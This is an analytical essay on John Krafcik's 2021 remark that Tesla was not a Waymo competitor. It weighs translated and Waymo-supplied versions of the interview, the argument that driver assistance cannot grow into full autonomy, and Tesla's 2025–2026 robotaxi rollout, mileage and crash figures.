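# John Krafcik's 2021 remarks that Tesla is not a Waymo competitor

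## The January 2021 interview and what Krafcik said in it

In January 2021 John Krafcik, then chief executive of the autonomous-driving company Waymo, told the German business magazine *Manager Magazin* that Tesla was not a competitor. He said Waymo made a system that drives a car by itself, whereas Tesla made one that assists a human driver. He also dismissed the idea that driver assistance could be improved until it became full autonomy. Tesla was marketing its system to customers on more or less that basis at the time, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, replied on Twitter within days.

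### Krafcik and his interest in the matter

Waymo grew out of a self-driving car project that Google started in 2009, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns it. Krafcik joined the project in 2015 from the car industry. According to Electrek's *Former Waymo CEO on Tesla’s robotaxi launch*, he started as a mechanical engineer at NUMMI, a factory that General Motors and Toyota once ran together and that Tesla now owns. He then spent 14 years at Ford, where he was chief engineer of two large SUVs, and five years as president of Hyundai's American business.

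Krafcik was running Waymo when he compared it with Tesla in *Manager Magazin*. He stepped down on 2 April 2021, and Tekedra Mawakana and Dmitri Dolgov took over as joint chief executives, as InsideEVs' *New Waymo Co-CEOs Fear Tesla May Harm Or Slow Autonomous Tech* reported. By 2025 he sat on the boards of Rivian, which competes with Tesla for electric vehicle buyers, and Daimler Truck, which had been a Waymo partner since 2020. His later remarks about Tesla are therefore no more disinterested than his first ones, which is a reason to check them but not to assume they are wrong.

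There have been plenty of later remarks. In 2025 he gave *Manager Magazin* a second interview, about Tesla's plans for a driverless taxi service, and it is easy to confuse with the first. The line "There are many ways to fake a robotaxi service" dates from 2025. In January 2026 he was at it again, with the diagnosis that Tesla's software has a "bad case of myopia", in Electrek's *Waymo founder John Krafcik* (2026). (He did not found Waymo; the project was six years old when he joined.)

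### What each company offered in January 2021

Engineers usually classify driving systems on a scale from SAE International, a standards body, that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. A Level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a licensed human must supervise it constantly and remains responsible for the car. At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set conditions, such as one city in reasonable weather, and needs no human to supervise or take over. A Level 5 system does the same without those limits. The important boundary is between Levels 3 and 4. Koopman (2023) drew this distinction in testimony for a US congressional hearing on autonomous vehicles, separating computer drivers that may depend on a human from those that don't need one.

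In a Twitter discussion at the end of December 2020, reported in Torque News' *Why Waymo Has A Better Autonomous System Than Tesla*, Krafcik pointed out that human drivers are also limited by weather, roads and skill, so the difference between Levels 4 and 5 was minor. He wanted only two categories: driver assistance, for cars that need a person with a driving licence, and autonomous, for cars that do not. Waymo was revising its own terminology along the same lines in January 2021, and everything he told *Manager Magazin* about Tesla assumes this division.

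Waymo was running a robotaxi service in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, carrying paying passengers in cars with no human driver. The service had started with safety drivers in the front seat, and Bloomberg reported that all its rides there became driverless in October 2020. Anyone in the area could download the app and order a car. The area was small, at roughly 50 square miles according to InsideEVs, and so was the business. Krafcik told the Financial Times late in 2020 that well over a thousand people had taken tens of thousands of rides. His interviewer, Patrick McGee, had last heard that the fleet had about 600 vehicles, while Waymo's orders in 2018 were for up to 80,000.

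Waymo bought these vehicles, which are Chrysler Pacifica minivans, and added the Waymo Driver, its package of sensors, computers and software. The sensors include lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Jalopnik's *Waymo CEO Throws Shade At Elon Musk* described a lidar dome on the roof with an all-round view, more lidar units around the edges of the car, and several radars and cameras. The Waymo Driver also relies on HD maps, which are detailed street maps that Waymo makes in advance by driving cars around a city. The software compares sensor readings with the map. According to Self Driving Cars 360's *Waymo CEO says they don’t see Tesla as a competitor*, this reliance on maps is the main limit on Waymo's growth, since the cars can drive themselves only where somebody has made a map.

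Every new Tesla came with a basic version of the company's Autopilot system, and buyers could add the "Full Self-Driving Capability" package (FSD) for another $10,000, the price that *Tesla’s Autopilot won’t reach fully autonomy* (2021) gave that week. Despite its name, FSD was a Level 2 driver-assistance system. Tesla had released the first beta version in October 2020, and drivers using it had to keep their hands on the wheel, ready to intervene. It used cameras, a forward radar and short-range ultrasonic sensors, but no lidar. Fox Business' *Musk says Tesla beats Waymo at self-driving tech after Krafcik criticises it* accurately described the package as "not yet fully functional", since customers were paying partly for software that did not exist yet. Tesla said on its website that new cars already had the hardware for full self-driving "in almost all circumstances", and in December 2020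 Musk had said he was "extremely confident" of offering full autonomy to customers in some jurisdictions during 2021.

### Two versions of the interview

*Manager Magazin* published the interview on Friday 22 January 2021, a date inferred from *Waymo's CEO says Tesla is 'no competitor at all'* (Shalvey, 2021), a roundup of that weekend's coverage. What Krafcik said in the interview is less certain than the direct quotations in the English-language press suggest.

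Most of the English quotations appear to be translations of the printed German, and their wording differs. Bloomberg's report quotes Krafcik as denying that driver assistance can "magically jump" to autonomy. Electrek's *Tesla and Waymo jab at each other*, which has the fullest English text, uses "leap" instead, as do most other outlets. Shalvey attributes the "leap" sentence to Bloomberg, although Bloomberg printed "jump". Jalopnik mentions a Google translation of the article and mocks an evidently mistranslated sentence in it. CarBuzz's *Tesla Will Never Make A Self-Driving Car* quotes Krafcik as saying that Waymo makes a "completely different autonomous driving system", where the other outlets have "completely autonomous".

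Waymo then posted "somewhat different" wording on Twitter, taken from its record of the conversation, according to a notice Fox Business added to its story. Searches turn up neither that post nor the German text. But Carscoops printed a long passage that Waymo had supplied to Forbes. This is probably the text of the Twitter post, since it shortens "between" to "b/t", as people do on Twitter but not in speech.

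Waymo's passage is probably closer to what Krafcik said. As an American executive, he presumably spoke English, in which case the printed quotations were translated into German and then back into English. Waymo's passage also has "driver assist" and "car company", where the translations have "driver assistance system" and "automaker". Krafcik had used Waymo's terms with the Financial Times a few weeks earlier, and in 2025 he still called Tesla "a car company with a driver-assist system", in remarks quoted by Automotive World. But Waymo had an interest in softening a quarrel and chose which passage to release, so its record also calls for some caution.

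### The claims one by one

Electrek's translation and Waymo's record both have Krafcik saying "For us, Tesla is not a competitor at all", though Waymo's version begins with "no". In both, he also calls Tesla's driver-assistance system "really good". Johnna Crider took that as a backhanded compliment in her CleanTechnica article *Waymo Boss Takes Shots At Tesla & FSD* (2021). That reading seems right, because the praise places Tesla in driver assistance, a category Waymo had decided not to enter.

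The remark about steering wheels differs in tone between the two versions. In the translated interview, Krafcik says that Tesla warns drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, while "On our steering wheels it says: Do not touch." In Waymo's version, he commends Tesla for doing a "really good job," in its legal statements, of reminding drivers that they are in control. Both versions make the same factual point, and it was correct in January 2021. Tesla's own warnings placed its product in the driver-assistance category.

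Krafcik's best-known claim is about the path from driver assistance to autonomy. In translation, he calls it a "misconception" that a company can keep developing a driver-assistance system until it makes the magical leap (or jump) to a fully autonomous one. Electrek also quotes him as saying, "This is not how it works in practice." In Waymo's record, he says the company believes there is "a discontinuous step function" between the two, and that expecting to cross the gap some day is "a big leap of judgment and faith". A step function switches from one value to another without passing through anything in between, so by this analogy, steadily improving driver assistance does not bring a company gradually closer to full autonomy. For readers treating his remarks as a prediction, the translated version is firmer, because a misconception is false, whereas a leap of faith is only unsupported and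 might turn out well.

The translation and Waymo's record also differ on what Krafcik said about sensors. In the translation, he says Waymo's sensors are "orders of magnitude better" in robustness and accuracy than those other manufacturers have on the road. In Waymo's record, he says the difference of orders of magnitude is between what full autonomy requires of its sensors and what the "very basic and rudimentary driver assist systems" of the day could manage, so he is comparing two kinds of technology rather than boasting about a product. Neither version names Tesla in that sentence.

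Waymo's passage also continues past the point where the usual quotations stop. Krafcik goes on to say that sensing is just the first step and that "the really hard part" comes afterwards, when the software has to predict how everyone else on the road will move and plan a path around them. He thought Waymo was good at this and doubted that a company could master it while also being good at making cars. In Waymo's account, most of his technical case against Tesla was about software, though readers of the translated excerpts could easily conclude that it was entirely about Tesla's lack of lidar.

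Teslarati's *Tesla FSD’s vision-based approach critiqued by Waymo CEO* reported Krafcik's claim that a Pacifica or Jaguar I-Pace with all of Waymo's equipment cost no more in total than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, which sold for around $100,000 in the United States. He expected the hardware to cost about 30 cents a mile, excluding maintenance and staff. Ride-hailing trips cost $2 or $3 a mile at the time. Teslarati compared Krafcik's 30 cents with the 18 cents a mile that Tesla had forecast in 2019 for its own robotaxi network, which had not yet carried any passengers.

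### Headlines that went further than the quotations

Many headlines used the word "never," which appears in none of these quotations, in either version. CarBuzz wrote that Tesla would never make a self-driving car, "According to the boss at Waymo." Jalopnik and Carscoops wrote that Autopilot would never achieve full autonomy, which is closer to what Krafcik said. He denied that steadily improving a driver-assistance system leads to autonomy. That leaves open whether Tesla could get there another way, such as by changing its sensors or building a separate system from scratch.

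Outlets introduced other distortions as they copied one another. Bloomberg opened its report by paraphrasing Krafcik as saying that FSD would "fail to live up to its billing". Two days later CleanTechnica quoted that phrase as Krafcik's own words. Fox Business applied "orders of magnitude better" to everything Waymo was developing, although in its own fuller quotation the phrase describes sensors.

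### Where the line about a driver comes from

Krafcik's statement that Waymo's product is a driver comes from a Financial Times interview, not the German one. McGee interviewed him by video from San Francisco to close an event he was running with two other journalists, Peter Campbell and Joe Miller. Neither man names the event in the recording, but it took place in November or December 2020, since McGee speaks of "late 2020" and Krafcik refers to safety papers that Waymo had released at the end of October.

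About eight minutes in, McGee described Tesla as "to some extent" a rival and asked whether it was being reckless in letting customers use FSD on public roads. Krafcik responded to the point about rivalry without taking up the word "reckless". "Our product is a driver", he said, adding that Waymo was not a car company and so did not really see Tesla as a competitor. He had therefore made the claim at least three weeks before it made news in January, and had repeated the part about the driver on Twitter in between.

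Waymo's record quotes Krafcik as saying, "We're a company making a fully autonomous driver." The German interview contains a similar statement, but translations of it use "driving system" instead of "driver" and omit the comparison with a person who might be hired to drive any vehicle.

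## A driver rather than a car: in what sense Tesla was not a competitor

Krafcik compared the Waymo Driver to a human driver a few minutes after his remark about Tesla in the Financial Times interview. McGee had asked why Waymo fitted its equipment to ordinary minivans after building the Firefly, a small car with no steering wheel or pedals. Krafcik replied that US rules limited such cars to 25 miles an hour, but that this was not the main reason Waymo dropped the Firefly. He said a good driver with a commercial licence can drive a heavy truck, a motorcycle, a car or a bus, and Waymo wanted its own driver to do the same "without too much incremental effort". He said the driver was 99.9% of the problem, and the vehicles could come from carmakers, who were "happy to partner with us".

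This explains why he had answered a question about Tesla by saying that Waymo was not a car company. He placed "Tesla and other car companies" mainly in driver assistance, which he called "important and good". He also had a commercial reason not to call carmakers rivals. Waymo was fitting its system to Chrysler and Jaguar cars, had just taken on Daimler as a partner for heavy trucks, and hoped to reach private motorists through carmakers too.

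McGee asked two more questions about competition, neither of which mentioned Tesla. When he asked whether several driverless services might soon compete in the same city and drive down prices, Krafcik said the state of the competition was "fairly inscrutable" unless everyone disclosed more. When he asked who Waymo's biggest competitor was, Krafcik said it was "impossible to define that". These answers fit poorly with his confidence about Tesla. If outsiders cannot tell how far a company's technology has advanced, Krafcik could not tell how far Tesla's had. He could fairly reply that Tesla's product, at least, was no secret, since Tesla told its own customers to supervise it.

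### The argument, premise by premise

Krafcik never set out his argument formally, but it seems to depend on three premises: Waymo sells driving, Tesla sells cars with driver assistance, and companies compete only if they sell the same thing.

The premise about Waymo is true, although "driver" describes its technology better than its business. People in Phoenix paid Waymo for trips. Waymo also had a delivery business, Waymo Via, which was working with UPS and the car dealer AutoNation. A passenger or a shipper has no particular reason to care whether the company that runs the vehicle also built it. So not making cars could not, by itself, keep Waymo from competing with a carmaker that wanted to run taxis.

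Tesla's cars offered only driver assistance, but the company was also selling the promise of autonomy and planning a robotaxi network. Waymo was interested in private cars too. Krafcik told McGee that Waymo was working with carmakers on a car that people might subscribe to for six months or a year, after which it would join a ride service for the rest of its life. He said this was not "priority one" because a private car sits idle about 95% of the time. Still, Tesla was promising its customers a private car that would drive itself.

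The weakest premise is that competitors must sell the same thing. A railway and an airline sell different things but compete for the same travellers. Two drug companies can compete for years to find a treatment before either has anything to sell.

### Three senses of "competitor"

If competitors are companies that currently sell the same product, Krafcik was right in January 2021. A person without a driving licence could take a Waymo across the Phoenix suburbs but could not have a Tesla drive them, and nobody shopping for a car could buy a Waymo. The two companies overlapped somewhat, since a Tesla owner might leave the car at home and call a Waymo, but by that standard Waymo also competed with every carmaker and bus company in Arizona.

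Krafcik was wrong if competitors are companies seeking the same future customers. Waymo and Tesla both planned to sell driverless rides and wanted to put full autonomy into private cars.

He was also wrong if competitors are companies racing to build the same technology. Krafcik thought Tesla's method would not produce it, but a company can compete even if it is likely to fail. His statement to McGee that Waymo did not "really" see Tesla as a competitor is defensible as a description of the two businesses at the time. His claim in the German interview that Tesla was not a competitor "at all" is not defensible, because it also rules out the other two senses.

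The Australian technology site techAU made the point about future customers within weeks, in an article that Self Driving Cars 360 reposted. It called Krafcik's claim "ludicrous" and argued that by 2025, a person who needed to get somewhere would choose between the Waymo app and the Tesla app. A fleet manager would similarly choose between a truck with Waymo's technology and Tesla's own electric truck, the Semi. The argument works because it starts from what the customer wants, which makes the difference between a driver and a car irrelevant. But it applies to fewer places than techAU's tone suggests, because the same article said Waymo was unlikely to serve areas outside cities soon, including regional Victoria, where its writer lived.

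The best reply from Krafcik's side is that passengers would have a choice of apps only if Tesla had a driverless service to offer. techAU assumed it would, but Krafcik thought that improving driver assistance would never produce one. If he was right, the passenger in 2025 would open the Waymo app because there was no other. An announced plan also isn't enough to make a company a competitor, since any carmaker could announce one. But this reply makes his claim about competition depend on his claim about technology, because Tesla was a future competitor if driver assistance can grow into full autonomy.

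### Krafcik's test in 2025

By March 2025 Krafcik was saying that Tesla aspired to compete with Waymo but did not. In April, after Musk had told investors that Tesla would take more than 90% of the market, Krafcik told Business Insider that Tesla had never competed with Waymo because "they've never sold a robotaxi ride to a public rider". He added that Tesla hoped to compete some day but had failed "utterly and completely" in each of the ten years it had been talking about it. According to Electrek's *Waymo founder* of April 2025, Waymo was then giving 250,000 rides a week, while Tesla had just reported 1,500 trips in total, all for its own employees and with a driver ready to take over.

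The facts supported Krafcik, but his argument had changed. In 2020 he said Tesla was not a competitor because it was in a different business, whereas in 2025 his reason was that it had tried for ten years to enter Waymo's business and had not succeeded. Those ten years include January 2021, so by his later account Tesla was already trying to compete when he told *Manager Magazin* that it was no competitor at all.

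Tesla launched its Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025. It offered invited guests what Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi gets shade thrown on it by ex-Waymo CEO* called "driverless rides", with the driver's seat empty. But Electrek's *Waymo founder* of August 2025 described a safety monitor in the front of every car with a finger on a switch that could stop it. Crowdsourced counts put the fleet at about a dozen. When Tesla extended the service to the San Francisco Bay Area, the employee sat in the driver's seat. Krafcik said that if Tesla was trying to recreate the experience of taking an Uber there, it had "absolutely nailed it". He said he was still waiting for a Tesla robotaxi, since it was "not a robotaxi if there's an employee inside the car". This standard is fair to both companies, because it also excludes the rides Waymo gave in Phoenix with safety drivers aboard.

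Krafcik's April and August remarks together imply that Tesla would be competing with Waymo once a member of the public could pay for a ride in a Tesla with no employee in it. In April he also complained that Tesla accepted no liability for FSD's driving and had no "universal" robotaxi service, but these complaints were about Tesla's broken promises, and Waymo had no universal service either.

### Tesla removes its monitors

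Krafcik was still criticizing Tesla in January 2026. Mulach (2026), in *Elon Musk should be accountable for ‘broken promises’*, quoted him as saying there should be "some accountability" for Musk's missed dates and that the idea of personal robotaxis in people's driveways within two years was "silly". On 20 January, Electrek reported his criticism of Tesla's cameras and noted that Tesla had missed its latest deadline for removing safety monitors by almost a month. Tesla began removing them two days later. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) described the unmonitored trips as "actual robotaxi rides", which Tesla's head of AI said would involve "a few" of its vehicles.

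*The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin Without Safety Monitors* (The Drive, 2026) reports that a passenger's video showed other cars following the taxi with monitors in them. Krafcik had specified an employee "inside the car", so on a literal reading Tesla met his condition. But a taxi that needs a second car and its crew to follow it costs more to staff than an ordinary taxi, so this is weak evidence that Tesla was competing with Waymo.

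The service grew. By June it was driverless in Austin, Dallas and Houston. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously. Fort Worth followed on 2 November. *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, counted it as the seventh city without monitors, after the other three in Texas and three in Florida (Miami, Orlando and Tampa).

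Tesla employees can still intervene remotely. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, found five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal crash reports and questioned whether the system deserves to be called Level 4. Remote intervention matters for judging the technology, but Krafcik's test does not cover it. By that test, Tesla became a competitor in 2026, arguably in January and clearly by the autumn. Krafcik does not appear to have commented publicly on Tesla since it removed the monitors.

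### How large a competitor

The trade press had already stopped treating Tesla and Waymo as separate businesses. In April, Axios' *Mobility's new Big Three* (2026) put Tesla, Waymo and Uber in one market and called Waymo the clear leader. In June, Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) reported an index that placed Waymo first and Tesla fifth, behind the Chinese companies Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide. By then Waymo had 3,500 vehicles and was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 11 cities.

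In October a chart of driverless miles in Austin appeared to show Tesla ahead, and Musk said it had never been "a real contest". The chart came from Robotaxi Tracker, a community project that collects the mileage each company publishes. Lambert (2026) reported in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin without a monitor in the week ending 18 October, about 8% more than Waymo's weekly average of about 406,000.

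The two figures cover different periods, however. Tesla reports its miles weekly, while Waymo reports quarterly, about three months after the quarter ends, so Waymo's latest figure was an average for April to June. The chart therefore compared Tesla's best week, which was 30% up on the week before, with an average spring week for Waymo. Tesla may well have been ahead in Austin in October, but nobody outside Waymo could know, and on its usual timetable Waymo will not publish October's mileage until about the end of March 2027.

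The comparison is also more favorable to Tesla in Austin than in any other city. Across the United States, Tesla drove 558,000 miles in its best week, while Waymo averaged 3.90 million a week in the second quarter, seven times as many. If both Tesla figures are for the same week, Austin accounted for nearly four-fifths of Tesla's driverless miles, compared with about a tenth of Waymo's. In Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area, Waymo drove more miles a week in each area than Tesla did in all its cities combined.

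The national comparison has the same mismatch of dates, and it too favours Tesla if Waymo has grown since June. The ratio is very different over the same months. Waymo drove 50.7 million rider-only miles from April to June. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported that Tesla's total since it began was just over 380,000 on 22 July, so Waymo drove more than a hundred times as far as Tesla in the spring.

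Tesla has closed much of that gap quickly. Its total had passed one million miles by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), which works out at about 100,000 miles a week over the late summer. Six weeks later it was driving more than five times as many miles a week.

On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that included miles with a monitor aboard. Tesla could have reached 10 million without counting those miles. If it had matched its best week in every week from early September to 18 October, it would have had about 4.6 million by then and needed some 840,000 a week afterwards. That is 50% more than its October record, which is possible at the rate it was growing. Waymo's total was 271.3 million at the end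 of June. Kothari also puts Tesla's fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, a Robotaxi Tracker count based partly on crowdsourced sightings, so Tesla now has over a third as many cars as Waymo had in June. The fleet includes the Cybercab, a two-seater that Tesla builds without a steering wheel or pedals, as Waymo once did with the Firefly.

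## Whether driver assistance can be developed into full autonomy

Krafcik thought Tesla could not reach full autonomy by improving driver assistance, but Tesla now runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Whether this proves him wrong depends on where driver assistance ends and on whether he meant that Tesla's approach was impossible or only dangerous. He and Waymo have given several reasons over the years for rejecting the approach, and those reasons don't all support the same conclusion.

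### The licensed-driver test

In his Financial Times interview, Krafcik drew the same line as on Twitter, by asking whether a system needs a licensed driver in the car. Waymo changed its vocabulary to match in January 2021, when it stopped using the term "self-driving". Waymo wrote in *Why you'll hear us saying fully autonomous driving tech from now on* that some carmakers were applying the term to systems that needed supervision, and that customers who believed them might take their hands off the wheel. It named no carmaker, but Tesla's Full Self-Driving was an obvious example. Krafcik had used the term himself a few weeks before the change, when he spoke to McGee of a "fully self-driving Waymo".

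A system that needs a person to watch the road is driver assistance, however rarely that person has to act. In mid-2025, Fortune (2025) reported crowdsourced data in which customers using FSD had to take over in a critical disengagement about every 340 miles. A commuter might go a week or two without one. Even if the figure were 34,000 miles, FSD would still be driver assistance as long as somebody had to watch the road, because the driver cannot know in advance when they will have to take over.

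A Robotaxi with a safety monitor also fails the test, since Tesla would not run the car without that employee. But by the same test, Waymo's minivans in Phoenix counted as driver assistance while they carried safety drivers and became fully autonomous when the safety drivers got out, even if the software had not changed. The test therefore classifies how a car is operated, so it is an awkward basis for a claim about how software develops.

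A Robotaxi without a monitor meets Krafcik's test, because he asked only about a driver "in the car". But Tesla employees sometimes drive these cars by remote control. Motorhead found five crashes involving remote driving. Three happened after Tesla began removing its monitors, and in four the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describe nothing similar. Motorhead concedes that the remote driving does not disqualify Tesla from Level 4, which requires a car to reach a safe stop without human help but not to get itself moving again.

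### Attention

Google encountered the problem of inattentive drivers in its own product. Krafcik described this in a speech at the Frankfurt motor show, which Waymo published (2019). Within about a year of the project's start in 2009, its cars had completed ten difficult 100-mile routes without human intervention, and Google began looking for something to sell. Its first idea was a system called AutoPilot, which would drive on highways while a human watched.

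In early 2013 Google lent Lexus SUVs with this system to dozens of employees who had long highway commutes. They could take their hands off the wheel but agreed to stay alert and watch the road at all times. They knew that cameras in the car were recording them and that Google would take the car away if they broke the rules. The cameras recorded people texting, putting on make-up, turning round to deal with things on the back seat and using a laptop to charge a phone. One employee, driving to work before dawn, fell asleep at about 60 miles an hour. Google stopped the trial within roughly a month and decided to develop only systems that needed no supervision.

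Krafcik's explanation was that the system was too good. Drivers stay busy when they have to correct the car every few minutes, but they start to trust it after seeing it drive perfectly for a week. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and the driver misses one mistake in 10,000, so the car crashes once in a million miles. Engineers then improve the system so that it makes a dangerous mistake only every 1,000 miles. If the driver relaxes and now misses one mistake in 500, the car crashes every 500,000 miles, twice as often as before. If the driver misses one in 5,000, it crashes every five million miles, a fifth as often as before the improvement.

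So better assistance can make driving more dangerous, but doesn't necessarily. The 2013 trial could not settle whether it does in practice, because the trial lasted only weeks and had no comparison group, and Krafcik mentioned no crashes. It did show that people stopped watching the road even when they knew they were on camera.

Recent crash counts are also inconclusive. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reported a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. Customers were also driving more miles with the systems on, though Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than mileage. City streets, where driving is harder, made up 42% of FSD miles in Tesla's October report, up from 36% a year earlier, so the rise in crashes may have nothing to do with drivers' attention.

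Driver inattention is a danger only while the car needs a supervisor. It is a reason not to sell an unfinished system to the public, but it does not prevent a company from finishing the system.

### Sensors

The sensors on Waymo's cars have different strengths. Cameras capture the text on signs and the colour of traffic lights, but they work poorly in glare and darkness. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works equally well at night. Radar measures speed directly and works through rain, fog and dust. In a talk reported in Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov described a dust storm in Phoenix in which lidar detected a pedestrian who was barely visible on the cameras.

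Tesla uses cameras alone, arguing that people drive with two eyes and a brain, so cameras and a good enough neural network should be able to do the same. Cameras are also cheap, and Tesla has already put them in millions of cars. Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019, and Tesla has since dropped radar and ultrasonic sensors.

In January 2026 Krafcik criticized the comparison with human eyes. Electrek quotes him as saying that a car with seven five-megapixel cameras, all but one of them wide-angle, has effective vision of about 20/60 or 20/70. Someone with 20/60 vision must be 20 feet from a sign to read what a person with normal sight can read from 60 feet. Krafcik called this "myopia" and added that most of the cameras would fail the eye test for a driving licence.

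His figure is about right for a wide-angle camera. A five-megapixel image is about 2,600 pixels across, so a camera that covers 120 degrees has about 22 pixels per degree. Normal vision corresponds to roughly 60, which puts the camera's acuity at about 20/55. But this is an argument for better cameras rather than for lidar, since Tesla could fit sensors with more pixels. Human drivers also see sharply only in the direction of their gaze and can be distracted, while the cameras cover every direction at once.

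Dolgov makes a more careful argument. He accepts that cameras are "a very reasonable way to go" for a driver-assistance product, or for roughly matching a human driver. But he argues that a company that wants its cars to be far safer than human drivers will find that the improvement "flattens out way too early". This concedes a good deal to Tesla, since a car that drives itself about as well as a person does not need a licensed driver.

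### Supervised miles and the "false summit"

Waymo returned to Krafcik's theme in August 2026 with *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. The tenth lesson calls improving a driver-assistance system to reach full autonomy a "false summit", a climbers' term for a lower peak that looks like the top from below. According to Waymo, a system matures only when it is "solely responsible for the driving task", however many miles it has driven in simulation or under supervision.

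Data from supervised driving is probably incomplete. When a driver takes over, nobody finds out whether the car would have braked by itself a second later or hit something. Engineers can simulate the rest of the scene, but they have to assume how everyone else would have reacted. Drivers also prevent problems before they develop, and they handle situations that a driverless car would have to handle alone, such as a failed sensor or a police officer directing traffic around a crash.

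*Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* (O'Kane, 2025) reported that, by Tesla's count, customers using FSD (Supervised) drove about five million miles per major collision. At one critical disengagement every 340 miles, drivers would intervene nearly 15,000 times for every major collision. The two figures come from different sources and software versions, and most of the interventions probably did not prevent a major collision. But if one in a hundred did, the software alone would have had a major collision about every 34,000 miles.

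Tesla compares FSD (Supervised) with manually driven Teslas and with an estimated US average, and acknowledges that its estimate of the average depends on unavoidable assumptions. The comparison might show that people drive more safely with FSD than without it, but it cannot show how safely FSD would drive without a person supervising.

Waymo relied on supervised miles too. It gave its first fully autonomous ride on public roads in 2015, and had three driverless cars running at once in 2017 and a hundred in 2018, while many of its other cars still carried safety drivers. A company therefore needs supervised miles, but at some point it must also test a few cars without a driver. A maker of driver-assistance systems could do the same.

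Waymo also stands to benefit from the argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour the company with the most driverless miles, and that advances in AI could still provide a faster route.

The claim had changed by 2026. In the translated interview of 2021, Krafcik said that driver assistance does not develop into full autonomy. The 2026 post says that full autonomy "can only be safely achieved" with a purpose-built system, which leaves open whether a company could achieve it unsafely. The arguments from attention and validation support only this weaker claim. The argument about sensors would support the stronger claim if cameras could not see well enough for a car to drive itself at all, but Dolgov does not claim they are that limited.

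### Tesla's driverless rides as a counterexample

Tesla's unmonitored Robotaxis use cameras without lidar or radar, and their software is derived from FSD. Motorhead describes the software as a modified, "presumably safer" version of FSD. When the service began in 2025, the operator of the disengagement tracker told Fortune that he thought the Robotaxi software was close to the version in customers' cars, though probably newer. Tesla has not published a comparison of the two.

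The cars differ more clearly in how Tesla operates them. A customer can turn on FSD almost anywhere, whereas Robotaxis stay within areas that Tesla has chosen. Live in the Future's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents* cites a Reuters report from July that the newer areas were limited to quieter neighbourhoods outside the city centres. Robotaxis also have remote operators to help them out of difficulty, while a customer's car has only its driver.

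Tesla drivers still had to supervise Full Self-Driving (FSD) in late 2026. In August, Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* noted that customers remained legally responsible for their cars while FSD was on, although Musk had promised that unsupervised FSD would be widespread by the end of the year. On 2 December, Kothari still called the product in Tesla's passenger cars Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

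If Krafcik meant that no company could start with driver assistance and end up with a car that drives itself, Tesla has proved him wrong. It developed software for supervised driving, modified it, and now carries passengers with nobody else in the car. Counting the modified version as a separate system would make his claim almost impossible to test, since any company would change something before removing the driver.

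Krafcik has a better case if he meant that improvement alone would not be enough. After six years of updates, FSD in customers' cars still needs a supervisor, and Tesla has removed the supervisor only where it also limited the area and provided remote help. But Tesla did make that change, which looks something like the "discontinuous step" in Waymo's record of the interview.

### The safety records of the two fleets

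In *From the road* (2026), Waymo compares its rider-only crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance, based on human crash data from the same areas and period. Waymo calculated that over more than 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. It also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (95%) and 357 fewer with an airbag deployment (82%). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,026, and about three serious ones instead of 58.

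Waymo makes this comparison itself, although Quartz (2026) notes that the research was peer-reviewed and that the company reports its crashes to federal authorities. *More On Robotaxis* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) collects the main objections. Henry Liu, a professor who studies self-driving technology, says that Waymo controls which data it releases and has driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University points out that around half of Waymo's California mileage is driven without passengers, and an empty car has no occupants to injure. *More On Robotaxis* adds that Waymo should be compared with professional taxi drivers, who may crash less than the average motorist.

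These objections could shrink the advantage, but they are unlikely to eliminate it. Empty seats do not protect pedestrians, for example, and Quartz gives a 93% reduction in crashes that injured them. But Waymo had also been involved in two fatal crashes by the time it had driven about 127 million miles, though it was not directly responsible for either. Americans drive around 80 million miles per death, so Waymo's rate was higher than average, but two crashes are far too few to judge by. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take about two billion miles.

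Tesla's record is shorter and harder to interpret. In July 2026 its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, announced "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 miles without a monitor, and said this showed that experts were wrong to insist on lidar and radar. Tesla did not define "notable". Using reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal safety regulator, Motorhead counted 24 crashes in nearly two million miles by unmonitored Robotaxis: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. One of them put somebody in hospital. The count includes crashes that other drivers caused, so it does not measure how well the cars drive. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, put the Cybercab's share at eight in the two months after its launch.

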